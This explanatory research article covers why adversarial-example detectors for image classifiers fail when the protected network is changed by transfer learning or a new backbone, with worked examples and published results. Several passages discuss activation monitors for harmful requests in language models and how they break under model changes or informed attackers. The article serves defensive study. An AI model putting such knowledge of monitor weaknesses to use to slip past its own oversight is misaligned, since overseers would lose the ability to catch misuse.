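# Why adversarial-example detectors fail when the model they protect is changed by transfer learning

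## Adversarial detection, transfer learning and the claim that they do not mix

An adversarial-example detector runs alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs that someone has altered to make the model err. Developers usually fit the detector to one neural network. Transfer learning reuses a trained network as the starting point for a new task, which produces a different network, and the detector may not work on the new one. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) claimed in *Defending Against Misclassification Attacks in Transfer Learning* that it does not. They made the claim in one sentence, without an experiment, and that sentence covers several largely unrelated situations.

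### Adversarial examples and detectors

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, illustrate this with a photograph of a stop sign. The attacker changes the pixels too little for a person to notice, but the model no longer classifies the picture as a stop sign.

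An attack can reduce a classifier's accuracy almost to zero. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) trained a twelve-layer network to sort CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, into ten classes. The network classified 82.6% of the ordinary test photographs correctly. The researchers then altered only photographs it had classified correctly, using four published attacks, one of them in two versions. Accuracy on the altered photographs fell to between 0.2% and 7%, depending on the attack.

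One response to adversarial examples is to make the classifier harder to fool. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which computes a score for each input and flags the ones that look adversarial. Whoever runs the system decides what happens to a flagged input. For example, the system might refuse it or pass it to a person. Many detectors compute their score from the classifier's activations, the numbers that each layer outputs for a given input, while others use only the input image.

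To turn scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold and flags every input that scores at or above it. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector then flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Suppose the threshold gives a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and that 10,000 clean images and ten adversarial ones arrive in a day. The operator gets about nine correct alarms and 500 false ones. A detector with respectable-looking rates can therefore be useless in practice, and the false-positive rate is usually what makes it so. (Readers who open the paper by Wu and colleagues should know that they use "positive" the other way round, for an input that the system accepts as clean.)

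Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random adversarial input scores above a random clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Feinman and colleagues reported 0.926 on handwritten digits, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on photographs of house numbers, counting both ordinary images and images with harmless random noise as clean. These figures are averages, and the AUC varied considerably between attacks. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.72 for the simplest attack, which alters the image in a single step, and 0.95 for one that takes many small steps and continues well after the network has started to misclassify the image.

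A detector can have a high AUC even when its old threshold no longer works. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but clean inputs start to exceed the old threshold and get flagged as adversarial.

### How a student comes from a teacher

Training a large image classifier from scratch takes a lot of labelled data and computing time. Google's InceptionV3 needed about 1.28 million labelled images and two weeks on eight graphics processors, according to *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018). Most companies don't have that much labelled data for their own problem, so they start from a network that somebody else has trained (the teacher) and use it to build a new one (the student).

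In transfer learning, a developer builds a student model by copying the first N−1 layers of an N-layer teacher, including their weights. The teacher's last layer has outputs for the teacher's classes, so the developer replaces it with a new layer that has one output for each class of the new task. The developer then trains the student on its own data with the first K layers frozen, meaning their weights stay fixed and only the last N−K layers change. The part of the model that turns internal features into class scores is called the head, and everything before it is the backbone.

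K determines how much of the teacher stays unchanged. If K is N−1, training changes only the new head. With a smaller K, the later layers of the backbone change too. If K is zero, training can change every weight, but it starts from the teacher's values rather than random ones. Training some or all of the copied weights further is called fine-tuning.

Starting from the teacher's weights can make the difference between a working model and none. Wang and colleagues gave a student ten photographs of each of 65 people, and it reached 93.47% accuracy. A network with the same architecture and random starting weights did little better than guessing. They also built students for four tasks, each in all three ways, with more training data:

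| Student's task | Only the head trained | Later layers trained too | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16 layers copied) | 75.85% |
| Irises (1,000 people) | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16) | 81.72% |
| Traffic signs (43 kinds) | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16) | 94.39% |
| Flowers (102 kinds) | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50) | 95.59% |

The usual advice is to train more layers the further the new task is from the old one. This matches the results for faces and flowers. The face student came from a face-recognition teacher and did best with almost every layer frozen, while the flower student came from a general object-recognition teacher and did best with no layers frozen. The iris student fits the advice poorly, because its teacher was also trained on general objects, yet changing only the head worked as well as any other option. Choosing K therefore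 takes some trial and error, and anyone who maintains a detector cannot infer from the task alone how much of the network has changed.

Wu and colleagues used two student models. For faces, they started from VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained on 2.6 million photographs of faces, and trained a new last layer to recognise 83 public figures from 7,470 pictures, ninety per person. For traffic signs, they started from VGG16, another 16-layer network, trained to classify everyday objects using ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million photographs. They froze the first ten layers and retrained the rest on 39,209 images to sort traffic signs into 43 kinds.

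A detector would face very different conditions in these two students. In the face student, the first fifteen layers are unchanged from the teacher, so a photograph produces the same activations in them as before. Some of the people are also the same. Wang and colleagues used the same set of 83 celebrities and removed 18 who were already among the teacher's classes, leaving 65 in their own face task. In the traffic-sign student, several layers have new weights, and the usual input has narrowed from objects of all kinds to road signs.

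### The sentence and what stands behind it

Wu and colleagues make the claim in their paper's introduction, leading up to a new defence. They write that most existing defences do not suit transfer learning. Their first example is adversarial detection, which they say fails "since the new model structures and weights are modified". In a June 2020 revision, they tidy the grammar and write that detection "loses its ability". For this example, they cite the detector of Feinman and colleagues.

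Elsewhere, the 2019 text makes the broader claim that defences based on knowledge of the original model fail on the student. The corresponding passage in the 2020 revision is more careful. It applies the argument to a single defence against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training) and says that this defence "cannot be directly used" against the attacks in question. The word "directly" leaves open the possibility that the defence might work well if someone adapted it.

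No experiment in the paper tests the claim. Wu and colleagues compare their own defence, a group of pruned classifiers, with two proposed by Wang and colleagues. One of those randomly drops pixels from the input, and the other retrains the student to make its internal features less like the teacher's. Neither is a detector of the kind the introduction dismisses. Wu and colleagues never ran Feinman and colleagues' method on a teacher, on a student, or on a student after refitting. They also left out students with every layer retrained, because the attack they wanted to stop works less well on those. That choice is sensible for a paper about the attack, but it excludes the case where the weights change most, in which one would expect a detector to perform worst.

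The sentence may still be correct, and the defence that the paper proposes does not depend on it. But it is a plausible guess made in an introduction, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a finding.

The claim is best dated to 2019 and 2020, when the wording is on record, rather than to the paper's final form. The latest version, from February 2022, is retitled *Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) published the work under that title in a security journal. The abstract refers to "prior problematic defences" and does not mention detectors. The 2019 abstract did not mention them either, so the omission is not a retraction.

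### Three questions in one

"Detection loses its ability" could mean that an old detector fails on a new network, that this type of detection cannot work on a student model, or that it does not stop the attacks that threaten student models. Testing each one requires a different experiment.

**Does a frozen detector work on the student?** A frozen detector is one that its operator carries over to the changed model without refitting anything, including the threshold. The test is to fit a detector on the teacher, run it on the student's ordinary images and on adversarial examples that fool the student, and count the alarms. The reason Wu and colleagues give, that the structure and weights are modified, bears on this question more than on the other two, but it does not settle it. In their own face student, fifteen of the sixteen layers are unmodified, so a detector that uses only those layers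 receives the same numbers for the same picture as it did on the teacher. It may have nothing to compare them with, though, if it keeps a store of examples for each class and the classes are now different people.

Rezaei and Liu give another reason for doubt. They point out that ordinary retraining does not change the backbone very much, and that even a student with every layer retrained stays close to its teacher. They were concerned that this closeness helps attackers. It might also help a frozen detector, but a backbone similar enough for an attack to transfer is not necessarily similar enough for the detector's threshold to still work.

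The closest evidence that a refitted detector, meaning one of the same kind fitted anew on the changed model, can work on a student comes from Feinman and colleagues, who write that their method "generalizes well across different architectures". They fitted a separate detector for each of three networks and did not move any detector from one network to another. Their result therefore shows that the method can work on more than one network, which is encouraging for refitting but irrelevant to a frozen detector. Even for refitting, the evidence is indirect, because none of the three networks was a student.

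Refitting the detector may take more work and data than a small project can manage. Feinman and colleagues used each of their four attacks to produce adversarial versions of every training image that the network had classified correctly, then fitted the detector on the results. Half of their score depends on how close an input's activations lie to those of training images of the same class, an estimate that improves with more images. People usually train a student model because data are scarce. Ninety photographs per person may be plenty for training a new head but too few for a good detector.

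Teachers are often public, and an attacker who has the teacher can prepare an image against a student without seeing the student's weights. Wang and colleagues did this by altering an image until the teacher's activations for it resembled those for an image from another class. Feinman and colleagues fitted and tested their detector on four other attacks. A detector might miss Wang's images even on the original teacher, in which case transfer learning would have exposed a gap that already existed. Wu and colleagues set out to stop this attack, so they may have had such a gap in mind, but the reason they give concerns the network rather than the attack.

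The argument that adversarial detection and transfer learning do not mix does not cover detectors that score only the image. Changing the model's weights does not itself make such a detector fail, because the detector never used them. It can still fail if the student model's images differ from those its builders used to set the threshold.

The word "modified" thus has to cover at least four separate changes, which need not happen together:

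- **Structure:** the student has a new head, usually with a different number of outputs, and its builder may add or remove other layers as well.
- **Weights:** training alters whichever layers are not frozen, so the same image can produce different activations from the ones the detector's builders saw.
- **Ordinary inputs:** the clean images that reach the student can differ from the teacher's, which can move a detector's scores even where every weight in the backbone is the same.
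- **Source of the attack:** the adversarial examples may come from someone who computed them on the public teacher, and not on the network that the detector protects.

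## What a detector stores about the network it protects

A detector that uses a network's activations consists of a formula and a set of numbers that its builders saved when they fitted it. For an input x, let h₁(x), …, hₙ(x) be the activations of the network's n layers. The detector computes a score

s(x) = g(h₁(x), …, hₙ(x); θ)

and flags x if s(x) ≥ τ. Here g is the formula, θ stands for the stored quantities and τ is the threshold. The network produces new activations for every input, but θ and τ stay the same until somebody refits them. If a developer moves the detector to a student unchanged, the activations come from the student while θ and τ still describe the teacher.

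Most published detectors have this form, according to the survey in *Learning to Verify* (2026). What θ contains varies between detectors and determines whether a detector still works after a given change to the network.

### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

The detector that Wu and colleagues had in mind, by Feinman and colleagues, combines two numbers. The first measures how close an image's activations lie to those of training images. The network classifies x, say as class t, and the detector compares the activations in the last hidden layer, h(x), with the stored activations of the m training images of class t:

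K(x) = (1/m) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

A training image whose activations nearly match those of x adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. A low K suggests that x is adversarial, so the detector uses −log K as its score.

The bandwidth σ determines how far away a training image must be to count as distant, and a good value for one network can be useless for another. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports tuned values for three networks, with σ at 3.79 for handwritten digits, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for house numbers. A training image at distance 1 adds 0.93 to the sum when σ is 3.79, but less than a millionth when σ is 0.26.

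The second number uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units. Feinman and colleagues leave dropout on after training, run the same image through the network T = 50 times and measure how much the outputs ŷᵢ vary around their average ȳ:

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢ·ŷᵢ − ȳ·ȳ

Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty measure needs no stored activations, but it does need a network with dropout layers, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) considers a drastic limitation. The measure averages uncertainty over the output nodes, so its values for a student with 83 outputs will not be on the same scale as those for a teacher with ten.

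Each number reveals attacks that the other does not. On CIFAR-10, the attack that continues well after the network misclassifies the image raised the uncertainty of only 4% of images but lowered the density of 98.8%. Feinman and colleagues therefore standardise both numbers and feed them into a logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds the results.

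The detector stores the last-layer activations of the training images, sorted by class, as well as σ, the averages and standard deviations used for standardising, the regression weights and the threshold. Only the regression weights required adversarial examples, so a developer could avoid running an attack by using the density alone, with a threshold set on clean images.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

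Ma and colleagues measure how the distances from an image to its neighbours are spread out, rather than how large they are. They use this spread to estimate local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the number of dimensions that the data around a point fill. In many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so a point's nearest neighbours tend to be at almost equal distances from it. Ma and colleagues expected an adversarial change to raise the LID because it can push an image in any direction, including those in which ordinary images hardly vary.

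If r₁, …, rₖ are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of about 1.4. Three neighbours at distances 3, 3.5 and 4 give an LID of about 7.1, even though the farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases.

The neighbours come from a random batch of 100 normal training images, with k set to 20 or 30. Ma and colleagues calculate one LID per layer, counting pooling, dropout and similar operations as layers, so their twelve-layer CIFAR-10 network yields 26 numbers per image. A logistic regression combines these into one score. To train it, they make an adversarial version and a randomly noisy version of each normal image, and label the normal and noisy images as harmless.

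This detector stores the reference batch, k, one regression weight per layer and the threshold. The reference batch has no class labels, so the detector depends less on the class list than the density method does.

How transfer learning affects the detector depends largely on what the developer saved as the reference batch. In the published procedure, the batch consists of images, and the network computes their activations. If the developer keeps the images and runs them through the student, the reference activations change with the network. Only the regression weights and threshold then remain from the teacher, so the detector is already partly refitted. If the developer saved the teacher's activations to avoid computing them again, the detector measures distances between the student's activations and the teacher's. The same choice arises with kernel density.

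The useful signal in LID also comes from the layers that a developer replaces or retrains first in transfer learning. On CIFAR-10, scores from individual layers began to separate adversarial images from other images only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and separated them best at the final softmax layer, which outputs the class probabilities.

### Mahalanobis distance to class means

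Storing activations for every training image takes a lot of space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead summarise each class by its mean activations μᵢ and describe the spread around all the means with one shared covariance matrix S. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

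M(x) = minᵢ (h(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μᵢ)

Multiplying by S⁻¹ makes the distance relative to the usual spread, so a deviation of a given size counts for much less in a direction where clean images vary a lot than in one where they hardly vary. The formula treats the activations of each class as normally distributed, with the same spread for every class.

For a network with 100 classes and 512 numbers in its last hidden layer, like one that Lee and colleagues use, the class means contain 51,200 numbers and the covariance matrix contains 262,144. All of them come from clean, labelled training images.

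The full method repeats this at several layers and adds up the distances, weighted by a logistic regression. It also shifts each image slightly towards the nearest class mean before the final measurement, which helped separate normal from abnormal images. For adversarial detection, Lee and colleagues fitted the regression on a tenth of the test images and attacked versions of them, so the layer weights required adversarial examples, although the means and covariances did not. Early layers often gave better scores than the last one, in contrast to what Ma and colleagues found for LID. If a Mahalanobis detector relies on early layers, more of its stored statistics should still apply to a student whose early layers are frozen.

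Lee and colleagues also describe how to add a class without retraining the network. They run the new images through it, calculate the mean of their features and update the shared covariance. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) calculates means for new classes but keeps the old covariance. Both papers use these methods to recognise new classes, not to detect attacks on them, but somebody refitting the detector to a student with a frozen backbone would do the same kind of calculation.

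The covariance of a 512-unit layer can be inverted only if the student model has at least 512 more images than classes. The face student of Wu and colleagues has 90 photographs of each of 83 people, which is plenty. Ten photographs of each of 65 people would be just enough to compute the inverse, but the estimate would be poor.

LID and Mahalanobis distance are old methods for this field, but recent papers still use them. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its own adversarial-example detector with both, and *MahaVar* (2026) builds a detector of unfamiliar inputs on the class means and shared covariance used in Mahalanobis distance.

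### A trained classifier on activations

Instead of using statistics, one can train a second network to recognise adversarial examples from the activations of the first. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained an image classifier as usual and used an attack to make an adversarial version of every training image. They then froze the classifier and trained a small network, attached to one of its layers, to distinguish the original images from the adversarial ones.

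This detector stores everything it has learned about the classifier in its own weights. It has no class means to look up or reference images to run again. Its first layer has a fixed input size, so the classifier layer it attaches to must keep its width. The builder also has to choose that layer. On CIFAR-10, a middle layer worked best for most of the attacks, but a later one worked best for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. Of the four kinds of detector, this one depends most on adversarial examples because it can't be trained without them.

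Language models have monitors of much the same design, but these look for harmful requests, not adversarial examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an activation probe as a small model trained on the hidden states of the model it will monitor. In the simplest version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the stored quantities are a set of weights w and a constant b, which turn the activations u into a probability:

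p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·u + b)))

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses the same last step in a larger monitor with about 350,000 trained parameters. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the monitor caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test.

Such a monitor is easier to refit than an image detector in one respect, because the developer can reuse the labelled text. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs by running recorded conversations, some of them generated by other models, through the model they wanted to monitor. A harmful request is still harmful when that model changes. An adversarial image, however, may no longer fool the student, so the developer has to check the old images and probably make new ones.

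### How well they work on an unchanged network

These detectors make many mistakes even on the network they were built for, so a fair test of a detector on a student should not take perfect detection as the baseline. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors, including those of Feinman and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues, and found all of them weak against attackers who knew about them, even though the protected networks had not changed. Their paper predates LID and Mahalanobis detectors, but *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the Mahalanobis method as vulnerable to informed attackers too.

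LID can fail even against attackers who know nothing about the detector. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found it ineffective when the adversarial examples were made on a different network. This is a serious problem for a student, because an attacker can easily make adversarial examples on the public teacher.

Ordinary performance varies a lot as well. Ma and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.989 for LID on CIFAR-10 against Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which searches for a small change that causes a misclassification. Lee and colleagues fitted LID to two other CIFAR-10 networks and got 0.80 and 0.82 against the same type of attack. The two papers differ in more than the network, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, a detector refitted on a student may not reach the published figure.

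An AUC is also a poor guide to the alarms an operator will see. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) reports detection and false-alarm rates at fixed thresholds. In one comparison on four attacks that don't need the network's weights, the density-and-uncertainty detector caught 77% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 7% of clean ones. LID caught 68% and wrongly flagged 6%.

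The stored regression weights are particularly fragile because they depend on the attack used in training. Lee and colleagues trained several detectors on a one-step attack and tested them on a many-step version. On one CIFAR-10 network, a detector combining kernel density with the classifier's confidence had an AUC of 0.968 when its training included the many-step attack and 0.031 when it did not. In the second case, it ranked almost every adversarial image as less suspicious than the clean ones, which suggests that its weights had the wrong sign for this attack. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.995.

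### What each change does to the stored quantities

A stored quantity can become undefined or misplaced. It is undefined if the formula no longer has an input it needs, for example when the student predicts a class that has no stored mean. This usually causes an error that somebody notices. A quantity is misplaced if the formula still produces a number but compares the activations with the wrong reference. This is more dangerous because the detector's scores still look ordinary.

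The table covers each change separately. "New head" means different classes on a frozen backbone, "changed weights" means a fine-tuned backbone with the same layers and classes, and "new data" means a different kind of ordinary image for the same classes and network.

| Stored quantity | New head | Changed weights | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference activations from the backbone | Stay valid | Misplaced | Misplaced |
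| Reference activations from the head | Undefined | Misplaced | Misplaced |
| Class list | Undefined | Stays valid | Stays valid |
| Class means | Undefined for new classes | Misplaced | Misplaced |
| Shared covariance and kernel bandwidth | Stay roughly valid | Misplaced | Misplaced |
| Layer widths | Undefined for the head only | Stay valid | Stay valid |
| Layer weights in a combining classifier | Misplaced if they cover the head | Misplaced | Misplaced |
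| Weights of a classifier trained on backbone activations | Stay valid | Misplaced | Misplaced |
| Threshold | Misplaced if the score uses classes or the head | Misplaced | Misplaced |

"Misplaced" can mean anything from a negligible error to a useless detector, so the cases in the middle column especially need to be measured. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that the AUC of monitors for harmful requests in language models held up on two successors of the original model, but a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another. If a developer replaces the whole backbone with a different architecture, every layer may have the wrong width for the detector. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), which tested detectors after such replacements, points out that converting the activations to the right width does not make them match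 what the detector learned.

The first column contains the most good news, because a frozen backbone gives exactly the same activations for the same image. Each layer's output depends only on the output of the layer before it, as Wu and colleagues note when they explain why attacks carry over. The first layer receives the same pixels in teacher and student and applies the same weights, so it passes the same numbers to the second layer, and so on up to the last frozen layer. (Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using running averages, can be an exception, since some software updates those averages during training even if the weights are frozen.)

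In Wu and colleagues' traffic-sign student, the first ten of the 16 layers are frozen. Metzen and colleagues attached one of their detectors to the same type of network, VGG16, directly after the fourth pooling layer, which receives the tenth layer's output. If the student's builders had started from the same copy of VGG16, this detector would receive the same numbers for a given image on the student as it did on the teacher. But it would have learned from the wrong images, because Metzen and colleagues trained it on ten kinds of picture, including palaces, bees and Persian cats, while the student's normal input is road signs.

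Only the head is new in the face student, so the density detector is missing only the stored activations for the new people. A developer can add them by running the student's training photographs through the network and storing the results under the new names.

Without that repair, a Mahalanobis detector can raise false alarms for some new classes and not for others, even though none of its stored means belongs to any of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a network trained on some of the CIFAR-10 classes, whose activations for a class left out of training overlapped heavily with those for a familiar one. The Mahalanobis distance separated the two with an AUC of only 0.537, with no attack on the network and no change to it.

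### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and its outputs for clean images of one class have mean (2, 0), with a variance of 0.25 in each coordinate and no correlation. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary squared distance from (2, 0) divided by 0.25. If the clean points are normally distributed, 99% of them score below 9.21, so the developer uses 9.21 as the threshold.

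A clean image with activations (2.3, 0.4) scores (0.3² + 0.4²) / 0.25 = 1.0 and passes. An adversarial image with activations (0.2, 1.2) scores (1.8² + 1.2²) / 0.25 = 18.7, and the detector flags it.

A developer now freezes the layer and trains a new head that adds a second class, whose clean images centre on (−1, 3). The two earlier images keep their activations and scores. But a typical image of the new class, at (−1, 3), scores (3² + 3²) / 0.25 = 72 against the only stored mean, so the detector flags it. Once the developer stores the second mean, that image scores 0. The adversarial image is equally far from both means, so it still scores 18.7.

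Suppose instead that the classes stay the same but fine-tuning changes the weights, and every point moves by (1.5, −1). Real fine-tuning would not move all points equally, but this keeps the arithmetic simple. The stored mean is still (2, 0):

| Image | Activations before | Score before | Activations after | Score with old mean | Score with new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2.3, 0.4) | 1.0 | (3.8, −0.6) | 14.4 | 1.0 |
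| Adversarial | (0.2, 1.2) | 18.7 | (1.7, 0.2) | 0.5 | 18.7 |

With the old mean, the detector flags the clean image and passes the adversarial one. It also flags about three quarters of all clean images of the class, up from 1%. If the points had moved by the same amount in the opposite direction, the clean image would score 13.6 and the adversarial one 62.9. The detector would then rank them correctly but flag both. In either case, recalculating the mean from clean images alone restores the original scores. The new mean is (3.5, −1) after the first shift and (0.5, 1) after the opposite one.

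## When the architecture changes

A student can differ from its teacher in structure as well as in weights. Besides replacing the head, a developer may add or remove layers or switch to a different backbone, for example a smaller one that runs faster. A frozen detector cannot run if a layer it needs is missing or has a different width. If the shapes still fit, the detector runs, but the quantities it stored from the teacher may not match the student's activations.

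### New heads, extra layers and new backbones

Putting a new head on a frozen backbone leaves class-based quantities undefined for the new classes. This may not cause an error, because software often stores classes by number rather than by name. Suppose class 14 was a kind of bird in the teacher and is the stop sign in the student. Whenever the student predicts class 14, a kernel-density detector fetches the teacher's stored activations for class 14 and compares the road sign's activations with those of birds. If the teacher has 1,000 classes and the student has 43, every class number the student can output has a stored entry, so the detector always produces a score. It will probably flag most road signs as adversarial.

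Adding a layer changes the activations after it but not those before it, provided the earlier layers are frozen. A detector that selects its layer by position, such as the twelfth, may then receive the output of what used to be the eleventh. Neighbouring layers often have the same width, so the detector may still run without an error. The failure is easier to notice in a detector that combines scores from every layer. The LID detector of Ma and colleagues, for example, has 26 weights for its CIFAR-10 network, so one extra layer produces a 27th score with no matching weight.

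Developers also remove parts of layers. Wu and colleagues, who prune copies of a network for their own defence, describe two ways to do this. Removing single connections keeps a layer's width, so a detector attached there still runs, but removing whole filters makes the layer narrower, so its output no longer matches the detector's input size.

Layers in an edited copy of a network can be traced to the original, but two separately designed networks have no such correspondence. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in language models in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. For 42 ordered pairs drawn from seven models, they trained a function to predict one model's activations from the other's, including how much each layer should contribute. The trained function consistently used a band of neighbouring layers, and restricting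 it to a single layer made every retrieval measure worse. For models of similar size, the usual shortcut of pairing layers at the same relative depth scored 0.727 on one of those measures, against 0.833 for the learned correspondence. A developer who wants to attach a detector to a different backbone may find that no single layer matches the one it used before.

A detector is also most likely to fail to run when the backbone changes. ResNet18, a common image network, outputs 64 channels at the end of its first stage, while MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, outputs 24 at a comparable point, so a detector built for 64 channels cannot process them. ResNet18 and ResNet34 have the same widths at all four stages, although they have 18 and 34 layers. A detector built for one will run on the other without an error, but it may no longer detect adversarial examples reliably.

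### Why equal widths are not enough

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)

and the output is y = 4h₁ − h₂. For the input (3, 1), the activations are (2, 5) and the output is 8 − 5 = 3.

Swapping the two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output the same for every input, because the network adds the same two terms in a different order. The first unit now computes max(0, x₁ + 2x₂), and the output becomes y = −h₁ + 4h₂. The same input produces the activations (5, 2) and the output −5 + 8 = 3.

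Suppose a Mahalanobis detector monitors the hidden layer. Its builders stored a class mean of (2, 4.5), a variance of 0.25 in each coordinate and a threshold of 9.21. The table shows its scores for a clean input and for one that it ought to flag:

| Input | Output, before and after | Activations before | Score before | Activations after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (3, 1) | 3 | (2, 5) | 1 | (5, 2) | 61 |
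| Suspicious: (4, −1) | 18 | (5, 2) | 61 | (2, 5) | 1 |

The classifier is exactly as good as it was, but the detector now flags the clean input and passes the suspicious one.

The same holds for any number of hidden units. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the output of such a network as

Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and constant of unit j, σ is its activation function and aⱼ holds its outgoing weights. Reordering the units only reorders the sum. There is a second freedom if σ is the function max(0, z) used above. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the output. Doing this to the first unit of the original network turns the clean input's activations into (20, 5), and its score rises from 1 to 1,297.

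*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) points out that one can also reorder the channels of a convolutional network without changing what it computes. A layer with 512 channels has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders. Because training starts from random weights and the training objective favours no particular order, two networks trained separately will almost certainly end up with different ones. A fine-tuned student, however, starts with its teacher's order, so drift within one architecture is a separate problem.

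Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) showed in *Git Re-Basin* that much of the difference between some independently trained networks comes from the order of their units. They took two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10 and reordered the units of one to match the other. They could then blend the two networks' weights into one that performed no worse than either original. In principle, someone could reorder a detector's stored quantities in the same way, if both networks have the same architecture.

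A classifier's head uses activations much as a detector does, so swapping heads between backbones is a fair test of the argument. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) swapped heads between two vision transformers of equal width. On ImageNet, a head had an F1 score (a measure of classification quality, here out of 100) of 80.91 on its own backbone and 0.07 on the other. A head trained for the second backbone scored 82.55, so that backbone still carried the information needed for classification. When they replaced the raw activations with each image's similarity to a fixed set of reference images, a head moved between backbones scored 44.72.

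In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) ran a comparable test on activation monitors that predicted whether a language model's answer was unsafe. They moved monitors unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The average AUC was 0.497, no better than guessing.

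They also tested the effect of input order alone, using monitors whose inputs were distances to 600 reference texts. Shuffling all the inputs lowered the average AUC from 0.812 to 0.524 on one dataset. Shuffling a monitor's weights the same way restored its original outputs.

### GraphRectify

In October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested what happens to an adversarial-example detector when somebody replaces the backbone, and proposed a method, GraphRectify, for adapting the detector. Their detector takes activations from four stages of the network, from early to late. At each stage i, it reduces every channel of the feature maps Fᵢ(x) to a single number and passes the results through a small trained projection Pᵢ, which outputs 128 numbers whatever the width of the stage:

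vᵢ(x) = Pᵢ(pool(Fᵢ(x)))

The detector treats the four vectors as nodes of a graph and connects them more strongly the more similar they are. Over two rounds, it updates each node with information from the others, in proportion to the strength of their connection. A small network then turns the updated nodes, the connections and a measure of disagreement between the nodes into a probability that the image is adversarial. The detector can therefore use relations between stages as well as the activations at each stage.

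To adapt this detector, the researchers freeze everything after the projections. They train new projections for the new backbone, along with a correction that depends on the old one. Every image runs through both backbones. If vᵢᵗ is the node from the new backbone and vᵢˢ the node from the old one, the detector uses

ṽᵢ = vᵢᵗ + 0.1 · tanh(Rᵢ(vᵢᵗ, vᵢˢ))

where Rᵢ is another small trained network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can move each of the 128 numbers by at most 0.1. The old backbone can nudge the new node but cannot replace it.

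The experiments covered three datasets: CIFAR-10, the house-number photographs of SVHN, and STL-10, which has far fewer labelled images. They also covered three changes of backbone and five amounts of training data for the new backbone, from 1% to 100% of what was available. The researchers attacked every detector in four ways and repeated everything with three random seeds, which gives 540 results per method. All four attacks were detector-aware, meaning they tried to fool the classifier and the detector at once, and they could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255.

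The main comparison is between the old detector used directly, a detector of the same design trained afresh on the new backbone, and the adapted one. These are the average AUCs:

| Change of backbone | Used directly | Trained afresh | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to ResNet34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
| ResNet34 to ResNet18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| ResNet18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |
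| All three | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |

Adaptation helped most with MobileNetV2, the backbone least like the original. It beat fresh training against three of the attacks and matched it on the one-step attack. With a fixed threshold, the adapted detector classified 70.8% of images correctly, compared with 66.5% for the freshly trained one and 42.5% for the old one used without adaptation.

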